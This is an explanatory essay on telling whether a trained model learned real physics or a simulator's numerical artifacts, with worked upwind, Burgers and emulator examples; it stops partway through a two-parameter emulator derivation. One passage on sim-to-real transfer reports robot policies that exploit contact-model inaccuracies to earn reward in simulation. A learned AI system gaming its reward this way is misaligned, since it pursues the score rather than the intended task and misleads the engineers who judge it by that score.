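# How to tell whether a model learned the world or its simulator's quirks

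## What it means to learn a simulator's quirks

A simulator is a program that approximates some part of the world, such as the flow of air over a wing, the joints of a robot or the weather. Machine-learning researchers use simulators to generate training data and experience because they are cheap to run, safe to fail in and able to produce as many examples as needed. No simulator matches the world exactly. Some regularities in its output are artifacts, which come from the program's approximations or numerical method and don't exist in the world. A model that learns from a simulator may pick up regularities of the world, artifacts, or both.

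A held-out test set, the usual check on a trained model, is of little help in detecting whether the model has learned a simulator's quirks. Researchers set part of the data aside, train on the rest, and score the model on the part it has not seen. This works tolerably well with photographs, since the held-out photographs come from the same world as the others. But when one simulator produces all the data, the held-out examples carry the same artifacts as the training examples, so a model gains points for copying the artifacts and loses points for avoiding them. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (Köhler, 2026) argues that if a crude equation solver supplies both the training data and the test answers, researchers cannot use the benchmark to distinguish a good model from one that reproduces numerical artifacts.

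Köhler lists five roles a solver can play in such a project. Three of them are producing the training data, serving as the reference against which researchers score the model's output, and serving as the baseline whose speed and accuracy the model has to beat. In the standard set-up, a single solver fills all three. Published datasets make this hard to change. Köhler gives the example of PDEBench, a benchmark for models of physical equations, whose users cannot replace the solver behind the data with a better one.

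A good held-out score shows that the model reproduces the simulator under conditions like those in training, which may be enough for someone who only wants a faster copy of the simulator. The score does not show which regularities the model has learned.

### Where simulator error comes from

Every simulator is based on equations that leave things out. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) surveys what robot simulators omit. Most treat links and joints as perfectly rigid, though real ones bend and vibrate. Few model the battery, whose voltage drops under load, so a simulated motor can deliver torque that the real motor can't. Contact is a particular problem because real surfaces deform, stick and slip. To save computing time, simulators replace this behavior with point contacts or small springs and dampers, which can produce internal forces with no physical cause.

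Even a simulator with good equations needs values for parameters such as masses and friction coefficients. Engineers can measure some of these only roughly, and some drift as parts wear. Tuning the parameters against measurements removes part of the error. The difference between the simulator and the world that remains at the best settings is called the model discrepancy.

Discretization comes next. A computer cannot store a continuous field, so the program keeps values at grid points and advances them in small time steps. *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (Roy, 2004) defines the discretization error as the difference between the solution of these discretized equations and the exact solution of the original ones. The error shrinks as the grid gets finer. Once the grid is fine enough, halving the spacing halves the error of a first-order method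 and quarters that of a second-order one.

Many methods also require solving a large system of equations at each time step, which the program does by repeatedly improving a guess. It stops when the remaining mismatch is small enough (Köhler gives a hundred-thousandth of the starting value as typical for single-precision arithmetic) or when it reaches an iteration limit. Any error left in the solution at that point ends up in the data.

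Simulation programs also have bugs. To check for them, Roy recommends running the program at two grid spacings on a problem with a known answer and seeing whether the discretization error shrinks as fast as theory predicts. Few realistic equations have known answers, so engineers choose a solution first and then work out which source terms to add to the equations to make that solution exact.

All of this checking of the mathematics is called verification, and it establishes that the program solves its equations correctly. Roy separates it from validation, which requires comparing the output with experiments to establish that the equations are the right ones. A finer grid will reduce discretization error, but it won't correct for a battery missing from the simulation.

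### Three things a model may have learned

A model that does well on held-out data from its simulator may have learned a regularity of the world. It may instead have learned the equations that the simulator's builders intended to solve, including oversimplifications such as the assumption that robot links never bend. Or it may have learned artifacts that the program adds while solving those equations.

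It is normal for a model to learn a mixture of the world and its simulator's quirks. Where the simulator is accurate, the world, the intended equations and the program's output all agree, and a model fitted there has learned all three, in the sense that nothing in its behavior could separate them. Elsewhere, a single learned quantity can contain both physics and artifact. *Deep Learning of Solver-Aware Turbulence Closures from Nudged LES Dynamics* (2026) mixes the two deliberately. It trains one network to predict a turbulence closure, which is a term that stands in for eddies too small for the grid to represent. The network learns this term for two numerical schemes, upwind and van Leer, with a label indicating which scheme is running. The upwind scheme damps the flow more strongly, so for the same coarse input its correction has to inject more energy than the van Leer correction, and the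 two predicted fields are visibly different. Since the eddies are the same in both cases, part of what the network supplies is missing physics and part is compensation for a particular solver's error. Anyone who read the upwind correction as a measurement of turbulence would therefore get the wrong value.

### An artifact worked through

Upwind damping is simple enough to calculate by hand. The advection equation describes a profile, say a band of dye in a steady stream, that moves along at speed c without changing shape:

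u_t + c·u_x = 0

Here u is the height of the profile, u_t its rate of change in time and u_x its slope in space. First-order upwind differencing replaces the slope at each grid point by the difference between that point and its upstream neighbor, divided by the grid spacing dx. With a time step dt, and with C = c·dt/dx for the fraction of a grid cell that the profile crosses in one step, the update at point i is

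new u_i = (1 − C)·u_i + C·u_(i−1)

So each new value is a weighted average of two neighboring old values. This averaging lowers peaks and fills troughs, and repeating it at every step produces something very like diffusion.

Bodnár, Fraunié and Kozel (2021), in *Modified Equation for a Class of Explicit and Implicit Schemes*, derive how much. They expand both differences in Taylor series. The one-sided difference in space equals the true slope minus (dx/2)·u_xx, plus smaller terms, where u_xx is the second derivative in space. The difference in time equals the true rate plus (dt/2)·u_tt, and for a profile that travels at speed c, u_tt equals c²·u_xx. Putting these together gives the equation that the program comes closest to solving:

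u_t + c·u_x = [c·dx·(1 − C)/2]·u_xx

The right-hand side is an unintended diffusion term. Bodnár and his co-authors note that the scheme approximates this modified equation to second order and the original only to first order. It therefore solves the equation with diffusion more accurately than the one its user wrote down.

With c = 1, dx = 0.01 and C = 0.5, the false diffusion coefficient is 0.0025. Diffusion with coefficient D multiplies the height of a wave of length L by exp(−D·(2π/L)²·t) after a time t. For a wave of length 0.1 and a time of 0.1, the exponent is −0.987, so the wave keeps about 37% of its height. The true wave travels exactly one wavelength in that time and keeps its full height. Counting steps gives the same answer, since each of the 20 steps multiplies the height by about 0.951, and 0.951 to the twentieth power is about 0.37. Short waves lose the most height, while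 a wave of length 1 keeps 99% over the same time. Refining the grid reduces the loss slowly. With half the spacing and the same C, the short wave still loses 39%.

Köhler points out that a single convolutional layer three grid points wide, with no bias or nonlinearity, is a finite-difference formula with learned coefficients. Such a layer can fit this solver's upwind data perfectly, with weights of 0.5 for the upstream neighbor, 0.5 for the point itself and 0 for the downstream neighbor. It would have zero error on held-out data from the same solver, but it would damp waves that nature does not damp. It would still learn the correct wave speed, because at C = 0.5 the upwind scheme moves every wave at exactly the right speed.

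The data alone can't show that the damping is false. A real fluid with a diffusion coefficient of 0.0025 would produce nearly the same data, and a method for discovering equations from data could reasonably report a diffusion term. The confusion gets worse when the real system has diffusion of its own. *Advection-diffusion equation*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, gives a steady example with a speed of 1, a grid spacing of 0.1 and a physical diffusion of 0.025. Upwind differencing adds a false diffusion of 0.05 in that problem, twice the real amount. Someone who tuned the same solver to match a fluid with a true diffusion of 0.075 would settle on a value near 0.025 and get good agreement, but the fit would get worse on a finer grid. This is one example of a general problem with calibration. According to the NPARC Alliance's glossary of flow-simulation terms, hosted by NASA, calibration improves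 agreement for one class of problems but may make the code less general.

Engineers know this and use upwind schemes anyway, because the obvious alternative, central differencing, produces spurious wiggles near steep gradients unless the grid is fine or the physical diffusion is large. The TU Delft chapter calls upwind schemes much more robust for nonlinear problems such as the equations of fluid flow. Developers knowingly accepted quite a few simulator artifacts in this way to get a program that runs without trouble.

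### Four settings

An emulator is a neural network trained to reproduce an equation solver's output with less computation. It usually predicts one step ahead, and users make longer predictions, called rollouts, by feeding each output back in as the next input. A small damping error per step compounds over a rollout just as it does in the solver. Emulators are the cleanest setting for testing whether a model learned the world or its simulator's quirks, because some equations have exact solutions and many others have a much more accurate solver available. Emulators don't always reproduce all of their solver's error. *Neural Emulator Superiority* (Koehler and Thuerey, 2025) reports that some came closer to an accurate reference than the solver that produced their training data.

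A policy is the trained rule by which a robot or software agent chooses its actions. Engineers often train a robot's policy in simulation and then run it on the real machine, which is called sim-to-real transfer. Training favors whatever earns reward in the simulator, so if the contact model permits a physically impossible grip that earns reward, the policy will tend to learn it. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can perform very well in simulation merely by exploiting modeling inaccuracies and corner cases. An emulator learns to copy the simulator's output, so it is exposed to an artifact about as often as the artifact appears in its data, but a policy can come to depend on a rare one. A common defense is domain randomization, which means varying the simulator's parameters during training.

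Weather models learn from reanalyses, which are only partly simulations. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by blending observations with a physics-based forecast model. The one most used for training is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which gives hourly snapshots on a grid of about 31 kilometers from 1940 onward (Hersbach, 2023). ECMWF's *ERA5* describes the blending procedure, called data assimilation. Every 12 hours at ECMWF, the system combines a previous forecast with newly available observations to make a new best estimate of the state of the atmosphere. The forecast model also fills gaps in the observations, since no instrument covers the whole globe at every height.

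The balance in ERA5 between real weather and the forecast model's behavior therefore varies by place and variable. Ouranos, a Canadian climate research organization, notes that reanalyses from different centers disagree more where observations are sparse, and that variables without any observations depend on the forecasting model alone. A network that scores well against held-out years of ERA5 may be matching measured weather in one region and ECMWF's physics code in another. ERA6 will replace ERA5 in phases, according to Hersbach, Bell and colleagues in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*.

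Researchers also train or test agents on simulated people. In robotics, these people are usually simple. Aljalbout and colleagues describe them as agents with predefined motion patterns and basic reactions to the robot, and list as a symptom that a policy may exploit wrong assumptions about human behavior. Elsewhere, the simulated person may be a language model instructed to reply like a customer or survey respondent. This setting is the hardest to reason about because there is no agreed equation for a person, and so no exact solution to compare with and no grid to refine. Of the checks above, only comparison with real people is left.

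### The simulator and the model need separate tests

In all four settings, a test can examine the simulator or the model that learned from it. Aljalbout and colleagues define a separate gap for each. The reality gap is a property of the simulator. To measure its dynamics part, one takes states and actions from the real system and compares what the simulator predicts will happen next with what really happens. The performance gap is the absolute difference between a policy's expected reward in simulation and in the real world.

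Either gap can be small while the other is large. Aljalbout and colleagues stress that a policy can transfer successfully from an inexact simulator if it is robust to the differences, so a robot that walks well outdoors is weak evidence that its simulator had the friction right. Conversely, a simulator may match measurements closely on average but still contain a flaw that the policy has learned to exploit. The performance gap can also mislead, since a policy that fails equally badly in simulation and in reality has a gap of zero.

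A simulator can be tested by comparing its output with measurements, without using the trained model. Finding out what the model learned requires a discriminating test, on which a model that learned the world would give different results from one that learned the simulator's artifacts. For the upwind solver, that means testing the model on short waves against the exact solution, because on a wave of length 1 the two models' results would differ by only 1% over the same time. Choosing such a test requires some prior knowledge of where the simulator goes wrong.

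## What a test can separate in principle

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the result of a discriminating test favors one explanation of a model's success over the other. It is the probability of that result if the model learned the world, divided by the probability of the same result if the model learned the simulator's artifacts.

Suppose a robot policy that learned real physics would succeed in 90% of trials at some task, while one that relies on a simulator artifact would succeed in 30%. Each success is then three times as probable if the policy learned real physics (0.9/0.3), and each failure is seven times as probable if it relies on the artifact (0.7/0.1). Eight successes and two failures give a ratio of 3⁸/7², or 6,561/49, which is about 134 to 1 in favor of real physics. Someone who initially thought the artifact explanation was ten times as likely should now think the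 real-physics explanation is about 13 times as likely.

If the artifact hypothesis predicts 85% instead of 30%, the same ten trials provide almost no evidence. A success now multiplies the ratio by only 1.06 and a failure by 0.67, so the result is about 0.7, which very slightly favors the artifact hypothesis. If the true success rate is 90%, it takes about 450 trials on average to reach 134 to 1. Few laboratories can run a robot that often for one comparison, which is one reason researchers combine simulated and real trials statistically.

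The ratio compares only the hypotheses it includes. If the predicted success rate is 90% under the world hypothesis and 30% under the artifact hypothesis, six successes in ten trials give a ratio of 0.3, which mildly favors the artifact hypothesis. But exactly six successes would occur only about 1% of the time under the world hypothesis and 4% under the artifact hypothesis, so a better guess is that both are wrong and the policy learned a mixture.

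A high score on held-out data from the training simulator is not evidence that a model learned the world rather than the simulator's quirks. Copying the quirks does not lower a model's score on this data, so a model that learned them is at least as likely to score high as one that learned the world. The likelihood ratio in favor of having learned the world is therefore 1 or less, however many examples the test set contains.

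### Fitting a simulator that is wrong

An obvious way to find out where a simulator goes wrong is to estimate its difference from the world using measurements. In 2001 the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a model for doing this:

observation = simulator(x, θ) + discrepancy(x) + noise

Here x stands for the conditions the experimenter sets, and θ for unknown physical parameters such as a friction coefficient. The discrepancy is an unknown function of x, which Kennedy and O'Hagan represent by a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over curves) centered on zero.

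Measurements alone cannot separate θ from the discrepancy. O'Hagan (2015) proves this in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*. For any value of θ, one can define the discrepancy as reality minus simulator(x, θ), and the simulator's output plus the discrepancy then matches reality perfectly. With unlimited observations, one would learn reality's true curve over the range of the data but still not learn θ.

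Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied what this does in practice in a 2014 paper, using an example they call the simple machine. The machine turns effort x into work. Its simulator is a straight line, work = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency, and the true value of β is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, so it follows a curve:

work = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x)

At x = 2 it produces 1.18 units of work, where the frictionless line would give 1.30. O'Hagan fitted the straight line to noisy observations of the curve without any discrepancy term, as people commonly do, and got these estimates of β, with standard deviations in brackets:

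| Observations | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the true value lies three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and more than six with 91. Extra data reduce the noise but not the bias, so the analyst becomes more confident in a wrong estimate. In the first column, the estimate happens to be close to the true value with 31 observations but moves away again with 91. The estimate also depends on where the observations lie, because the best straight line through a curve has a different slope in different places.

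A simulator can predict better with the wrong efficiency than with the right one. At x = 6 the real machine produces 3.0 units of work. The simulator predicts 3.9 with the true efficiency, β = 0.65, and 3.39 with the fitted value, 0.565. The fitted value gives the closer prediction because it partly compensates for the friction that the simulator leaves out. Predictive accuracy, even on new conditions, is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a parameter has its physical value.

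Adding the discrepancy term partly fixes this. The uncertainty range for β is much wider and no longer narrows around a wrong value as data accumulate, though in the simple machine the estimate still misses 0.65. Predictions within the range of the data become good and improve with more data, but predictions at x = 6 from observations between 0 and 4 do not improve, because far from the data a Gaussian process centered on zero returns to zero and leaves only the fitted simulator. O'Hagan's remedy is to build in prior knowledge, in this case that the loss is zero at zero effort and grows from there. An engineer would have to know this from the physics of friction, because it can't be learned from the fit.

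More data does help when the simulator has the right equations. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026), a robotics study, uses a second simulator to stand in for reality, with the same equations but different parameter values. It notes that fitting is then essentially guaranteed to converge, since the only remaining difference is noise that averages out. On real robots, the main errors come from effects such as unmodeled friction, latency and play in the gears, which adjusting masses and lengths cannot remove.

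Even with the right equations, an experiment may be unable to separate two parameters. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that nobody can reliably identify physical parameters that produce indistinguishable trajectories. For example, when a block slides to a stop on a level floor, the stopping distance depends on its starting speed and the friction coefficient, but not on its mass. More recordings of sliding blocks would not reveal the mass, but pushing the block with a known force would.

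### Equal scores from different models

Neural networks have the same problem on a larger scale, with millions of weights in place of θ. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, even with the same training data and model design. The paper compares this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations.

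The upwind solver gives a case small enough to work out. Take C = 0.5 again, and suppose that every profile in the training data is a straight slope. A convolutional layer three points wide fits straight slopes exactly if its weights add up to 1 and the upstream weight exceeds the downstream one by 0.5. These are two equations for three unknowns, so infinitely many layers have zero error on the held-out slopes. Three of them are well-known numerical schemes, and they treat a wave of length 0.1 on a grid with spacing 0.01 very differently:

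| Scheme | Weights (upstream, own, downstream) | Error on straight slopes | Wave height left after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwind | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 37% |
| Lax–Wendroff | 0.375, 0.75, −0.125 | 0 | 93% |
| Central differences | 0.25, 1, −0.25 | 0 | 229% |

The correct figure is 100%. False damping acts only on curved profiles, so the straight slopes contain no trace of it, and adding more of them would not help. For a layer this simple, gradient descent ends at the exact solution closest to the random starting weights, so the layer's behavior on short waves depends partly on those weights.

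D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in full-sized networks. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, then ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs designed to probe behavior that matters in use. Models with equivalent held-out scores differed on the stress tests in every application they examined, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

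They distinguish this from a structural failure, where the training data reward the wrong behavior. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink did predict the diagnosis in the data, so a network had to use it to get the best possible held-out score. Short waves from an upwind solver are like the ink, because a model has to reproduce the solver's false damping to score well on them. On straight slopes, a model can score well whether or not it has learned the damping.

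Retraining a model with several seeds helps to show whether the data favor the simulator's artifact or fit the right behavior equally well. If the retrained models differ on a stress test, the data did not determine which of the two they learned, and a researcher may be able to steer training toward the right behavior without losing held-out accuracy. If all of them fail in the same way, the data probably favor the artifact, and somebody has to change the data or the simulator.

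because the models also share an inductive bias, meaning the kind of function a learner tends to settle on when the data leave several possible, and a shared bias can produce identical failures too. Researchers can study that bias separately with an inductive bias probe.

### What agreement with measurements establishes

Real measurements don't contain the simulator's artifacts, but agreement with them is still limited evidence that a model is correct. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that verifying or validating a numerical model of a natural system is impossible, and that a match with observations confirms the model only partially.

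Part of their argument is that, as a matter of logic, a correct model's predictions will match the data, but a model whose predictions match may still be wrong. They compare this to someone who promises to stay home if it rains. Finding that person at home doesn't prove that it is raining. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors inside a model can cancel, often with no way for the modeler to notice. Errors cancel this way in the upwind solver tuned to match a fluid with a diffusion of 0.075, because its physical diffusion is too low by the same amount that its false diffusion adds.

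Oreskes and colleagues also criticize a common practice in hydrology. Modelers tune a model on one part of the data and check it against the rest. The match is usually poor, so they tune the model again, and the second part of the data becomes part of the calibration. Oreskes and colleagues suggest saying that such a model has "forced empirical adequacy". They accept that confirming observations are some evidence for a model, and that a larger and more varied set makes the model more likely to be sound.

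Engineers reply that they never needed proof. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) treats validation as a matter of degree, judged by the model's intended uses. Agreement within 5% on a pressure may be good enough for one project but useless for another. *Validation* (Roache, 2008) adds that comparisons with experiments must account for uncertainty in both the simulation and the experiment, and counts only data that played no part in tuning the model.

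Sornette, Davis and colleagues (2007), in *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation*, answer Oreskes and her co-authors directly. Statisticians have known for decades that one can't prove a hypothesis true, they write, and trust can still grow as a model survives more tests. They propose multiplying one's trust in the model after each test by

(p/q)^c

where p grades how well the model fits the new observations, q is a reference level for all other conceivable models, and c measures how novel the test is. If p is twice q, an ordinary test with c = 1 doubles the trust. A near-repeat of an old test with c = 0.1 raises it by only 7%, and a critical test with c = 3 multiplies it by eight. They also offer a version in which no single success can raise trust more than about threefold, while a single bad failure on a novel test can destroy it.

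The formula is less objective than it looks. Sornette and colleagues concede that c depends on expert judgment and that experts will differ, and they say their trust values are not probabilities. But unlike a count of successful tests, the formula gives much less weight to ten tests of the same kind than to ten different ones.

The engineers' reply is a good defense of using a model for a stated purpose, but it doesn't explain why the model is accurate. The simple machine shows that a model can be accurate for the wrong reason, and Oreskes and her co-authors are right that agreement with observations can't rule this out by itself. But their argument is strongest when the competing models agree on every observation anyone can make. The three numerical schemes above agree on straight slopes but give different results for a short wave, so a test that includes one can distinguish them.

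### Which errors an experiment can correct

New observations can correct some simulator errors but not others. *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds for simulators fitted to past records. One of its examples is a program that sends vans around a city to test people for HIV, using a simulator that predicts how many new cases each visit will find.

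The past records may mislead because of a hidden state, here the true prevalence in each zone. Suppose prevalence is high half the time, and a visit finds 10 cases when it is high and 2 when it is low. If earlier planners knew the prevalence and sent vans only when it was high, the simulator will predict 10 cases per visit. Vans sent at random would find 6 on average. The error of 4 is a confounding bias, and more records of the same kind will not shrink it. Sending vans at random removes it, because the decision no longer depends on prevalence.

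Parikh and colleagues divide the simulator's error into two main parts. The first, εʰ, is the shift between the conditions behind the old records and those in which the planner will act, including this confounding. The second, εᵐ, is misspecification, the remaining gap between the simulator and what its training procedure would produce with unlimited records and a perfectly suitable family of equations. Randomized experiments can identify εʰ wherever they are run, but they cannot reduce εᵐ, which is more similar to a solver's false damping than εʰ is.

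Their main bound limits how far a policy's value in the simulator can be from its value in the world. The value V is the total reward the policy collects, with each later step discounted by a factor γ below 1:

|V(world) − V(simulator)| ≤ [2/(1 − γ)]·(εʰ_r + εᵐ_r) + [2γR/(1 − γ)²]·(εʰ_p + εᵐ_p)

R is the largest possible reward in one step. The subscript r marks errors in the expected reward, and p marks errors in the probabilities of what happens next. Each ε is the largest such error over all combinations of state and action.

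With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the largest possible value is 10. A reward error of 0.01 adds at most 0.2 to the gap, while a transition error of 0.01 can add as much as 1.8. Transition errors matter more because an error about where an action leads affects every later step. With γ = 0.99, the same transition error gives a bound of 198, although no policy could be worth more than 100. The bound can therefore be too loose to use for long-range planning.

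A randomized pilot replaces the εʰ terms for the combinations it tests with a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving that error takes four times as many trials. The εʰ terms for untested combinations don't change, and εᵐ remains for all combinations.

The bound assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, policies that act only on what the planner can observe, and logged data in which actions depended on the hidden state. It also compares the simulator with a simplified world that has no memory of earlier hidden states. Parikh and colleagues treat the error from that simplification as negligible, which is doubtful unless the effects of past hidden states fade quickly.

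They describe εᵐ as irreducible, but it can be reduced in two ways. By their definition, it includes noise from having a limited number of old records, which more records would reduce. A modeler could also reduce the rest by rewriting the simulator with better equations. But no number of trials can repair a simulator whose equations stay the same, as with the straight line in the simple machine.

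The location of trials matters as much as their number. In a synthetic version of the HIV program, a wall with one gap divides the city. The simulator sets prevalence beyond the wall at 2%, but a cluster there has a true prevalence of 30%. A planner starting from the simulator and updating it with each day's results almost never sent teams through the gap, so collected almost no evidence that the simulator was wrong. After 400 days, this planner had found 58% as many cases as a planner with the true prevalence everywhere. A planner using the simulator to choose where to experiment found 85%.

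## Experiments with two solvers for the same equation

When an equation has both a crude solver and an accurate one, researchers can test directly what a network learned from the crude one. They train the network only on the crude solver's output, run the network and both solvers from the same initial state, and measure how far the network's and the crude solver's results are from the accurate solver's. A network that copied the crude solver's artifacts will have about the same error as the crude solver, while one that learned something closer to the equation will have a smaller error.

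The test can't show whether the equation itself describes the world, since both solvers share it.

### Changing the scheme around a trained network

The second solver can also go inside the model. Mohan, Chattopadhyay and Miller (2024), in *What You See is Not What You Get*, tried this with the Burgers equation, a standard test problem in fluid dynamics:

u_t + u·u_x = ν·u_xx

Each part of the profile moves at a speed equal to its own height u. Higher parts catch up with lower ones and form a steep front, called a shock. Diffusion, whose strength is the viscosity ν, keeps the front from becoming vertical. Mohan and colleagues treated the diffusion term as unknown. They used a small network to approximate it and an ordinary numerical scheme to calculate the u·u_x term, and ran the two together as one model.

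The training data came from a single 50-time-step solver run whose initial condition was a step of height 2. The solver used a first-order upwind scheme for u·u_x. Mohan and colleagues trained two versions of the model that differed only in their scheme for that term. One used the same first-order scheme as the solver, and the other used a sixth-order central scheme, whose error shrinks 64-fold when the grid spacing halves.

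The first-order version stayed stable on the training run and kept the main features of the solution even from a step of height 13, though its error grew steadily with the height. The sixth-order version was a much worse model, although its scheme is nominally more accurate. It developed large unphysical oscillations even on the training run, and it blew up at a height of 13.

Mohan and colleagues explain this with the truncation error, which is the part of a Taylor series that a numerical scheme leaves out. Training pushes the network to supply whatever the rest of the model lacks. Write B for the slope as the data's first-order scheme estimates it, A for the slope as the model's own scheme estimates it, and f for the network's output. The data then change at the rate −u·B + ν·u_xx and the model at the rate −u·A + f. These agree when

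f = ν·u_xx + u·(A − B)

If both use the first-order scheme, A equals B and the network only has to learn the diffusion. If the model uses the sixth-order scheme, A is very close to the true slope, while B differs from the true slope by the upwind scheme's false diffusion. The bracket is then about (dx/2)·u_xx, so the network has to learn a viscosity of ν + u·dx/2.

With the experiment's viscosity of 0.03 and grid spacing of about 0.063, the false viscosity is large. It is 0.063 where u is 2, twice the real viscosity, and 0.41 where u is 13, nearly 14 times the real viscosity. A network that has seen only heights up to 2 has no data from which to learn the larger value. The first-order version avoids this problem because its scheme produces the right amount of false viscosity at any height. Its stability is therefore a sign that the model reproduces the solver's error. Mohan and colleagues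 suspect that many such models extrapolate well only because of a lucky match of this kind.

The two versions had the same data, network and training, so the experiment is good evidence that the choice of scheme matters, but weaker evidence about the cause. Central schemes are prone to wiggles near steep fronts even without a network. Mohan and colleagues made sure that no combination of schemes was unstable on its own, but they don't show the sixth-order scheme running with the true diffusion term in place of the network, which would separate the scheme's wiggles from the network's errors. They attribute the first-order version's growing error to truncation terms that depend on the starting state, but a small network trained on one run would probably extrapolate badly even from perfect data.

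They repeated the experiment on the geophysical Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes tsunamis near the equator. This time the network supplied the term that carries the waves along, and the numerical scheme handled a third-derivative term that makes waves of different lengths travel at different speeds. The data came from a second-order scheme. A model with the same scheme fitted its training case almost perfectly, while one with a sixth-order scheme showed oscillations there. Both did worse on waves unlike the training case, and the sixth-order model was consistently less accurate. The equation, the missing term and the training method all differed from the Burgers experiment, so the effect isn't limited to one set-up.

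Mohan and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require test data. They calculated each model's Jacobian, a matrix describing how a small change in the current state alters the predicted one. If a single step's Jacobian has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value, some small errors grow. For the Burgers models on the training run, the largest eigenvalue stayed near 1 with the first-order scheme but rose above 1 partway through with the sixth-order scheme. The Korteweg–de Vries models predict 100 time steps at once, so only the relative size of their eigenvalues is informative. On the training case, the largest eigenvalue was about 20 for the second-order model and 60 for the sixth-order model.

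This check detects instability, which is only one possible result of learning an artifact. A network that learned the upwind scheme's false damping would pass, because damping shrinks small errors.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability of Learned States in Neural PDE Solvers*, found a similar dependence on the surrounding algorithm. With initial guesses from the same network, one iterative solver took fewer steps and another took more.

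### Networks that beat the solver they learned from

Mohan and colleagues scored their models against the same first-order solver that produced the training data, so they could not have seen a network improve on it. Koehler and Thuerey used a better reference and defined a superiority ratio:

ratio after t steps = (emulator's error after t steps) / (training solver's error after t steps)

Both errors are distances from the better reference, averaged over many starting states. A ratio below 1 means the emulator is more accurate than the solver it was trained on. This is possible because the emulator is trained only to match the solver over one step, on the states in the training data. It may differ from the solver on other states or over a long rollout, and some of those differences can bring it closer to the reference.

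Their simplest experiments use the advection equation, with the exact solution as the reference. One training solver was an implicit upwind scheme, which evaluates the slope at the new time instead of the old one. It stays stable with large time steps but damps waves heavily. It ran at C = 3, meaning the true profile moves three grid cells per step. The training data were 300 single steps, all starting from a wave as long as the domain.

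In rollouts from the same kind of wave, the ratio fell below 1 after some steps for nearly every network design they tried. This also happened with a more accurate training solver, an explicit upwind scheme at C = 0.9. When the starting states contained shorter waves, up to five across the domain, only a plain convolutional network generalized as well as their theory for simple linear emulators predicted. This network calculates each new value from nearby points. Fourier neural operators, which act on waves spanning the domain, and transformers, in which every point can draw on every other, showed limited ability to generalize.

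Koehler and Thuerey then varied how much the networks could represent. A convolutional network with a receptive field of four grid points reached a ratio of 0.73 after ten steps, against 0.82 for one with eleven. With two points the ratio stayed at 1.0, and with one it was 3.6. Fourier neural operators did best with two active wave components (0.59) and less well with twelve (0.88). The last figure fits poorly with the limited ability they report for a twelve-component network in the main experiment, so the contrast between local and global designs may be less sharp than they suggest. The trend within each design is clearer. A network needs enough capacity to represent the motion, but capacity beyond that tends to help it copy the solver's errors.

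For the Burgers equation, the crude solver stops after one round of improving its guess at each time step, which makes shocks travel at the wrong speed. The reference continues until the solution has converged. Koehler and Thuerey trained the networks only on the first two snapshots of each run, before any shock had formed. These are the median ratios over 30 random seeds:

| Network | Step 2 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
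|---|---|---|---|
| Dilated residual network | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| U-Net | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| Fourier neural operator | 1.01 | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| Transformer | 1.06 | 1.35 | 1.68 |

The dilated residual network and the U-Net are convolutional designs that take in a wider stretch of the grid. Both did better than the solver for at least part of the rollout, as did the plain network and the Fourier neural operator, but the U-Net and the Fourier neural operator lost their advantage by step 10. The transformer, which has no built-in information about which points are neighbors, never did better than the solver.

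The advantage also depends on how crude the training solver is. With two rounds of improvement per time step, the U-Net's lowest ratio was 0.97. With three or four rounds, the ratio never fell below 1, and with four it reached 1.84 by step 8.

The reference in this experiment improves on the training data only in the error from stopping early. It uses the same upwind scheme on the same 60 grid points, so it contains the same kind of false diffusion. The ratios below 1 therefore show that some networks partly avoided the error from stopping early, but not that any avoided the false diffusion.

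### A two-parameter emulator

Koehler and Thuerey also analyze an emulator small enough to solve by hand. It calculates each new value from the old value at the same point and the one upstream:

new u_i = θ0·u_i + θ1·u_(i−1)

The training solver is again implicit upwind at C = 3, which requires 4·(new u_i) − 3·(new u_(i−1)) = u_i at every point. Suppose the training data contain only waves of relative mode 0.1 (wavelengths per grid cell), so each wave is ten cells long.

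On a wave of relative mode φ, one step of any of these methods amounts to multiplication by a complex number. Its absolute value is the fraction of the height that remains, and its angle shows how far the wave has moved. With z = exp(−2πiφ), the numbers are

solver: 1/(4 − 3z)  
emulator: θ0 + θ1·z  
exact solution: z³

At φ = 0.1, z is 0.809 − 0.588i and the solver's number is 0.282 − 0.316i. Training makes the emulator's number equal to the solver's. Matching the imaginary parts gives θ1 = 0.537, and matching the real parts then gives θ0 = −0.153. The fit is exact, so the emulator would show no error on held-out waves of the same length.

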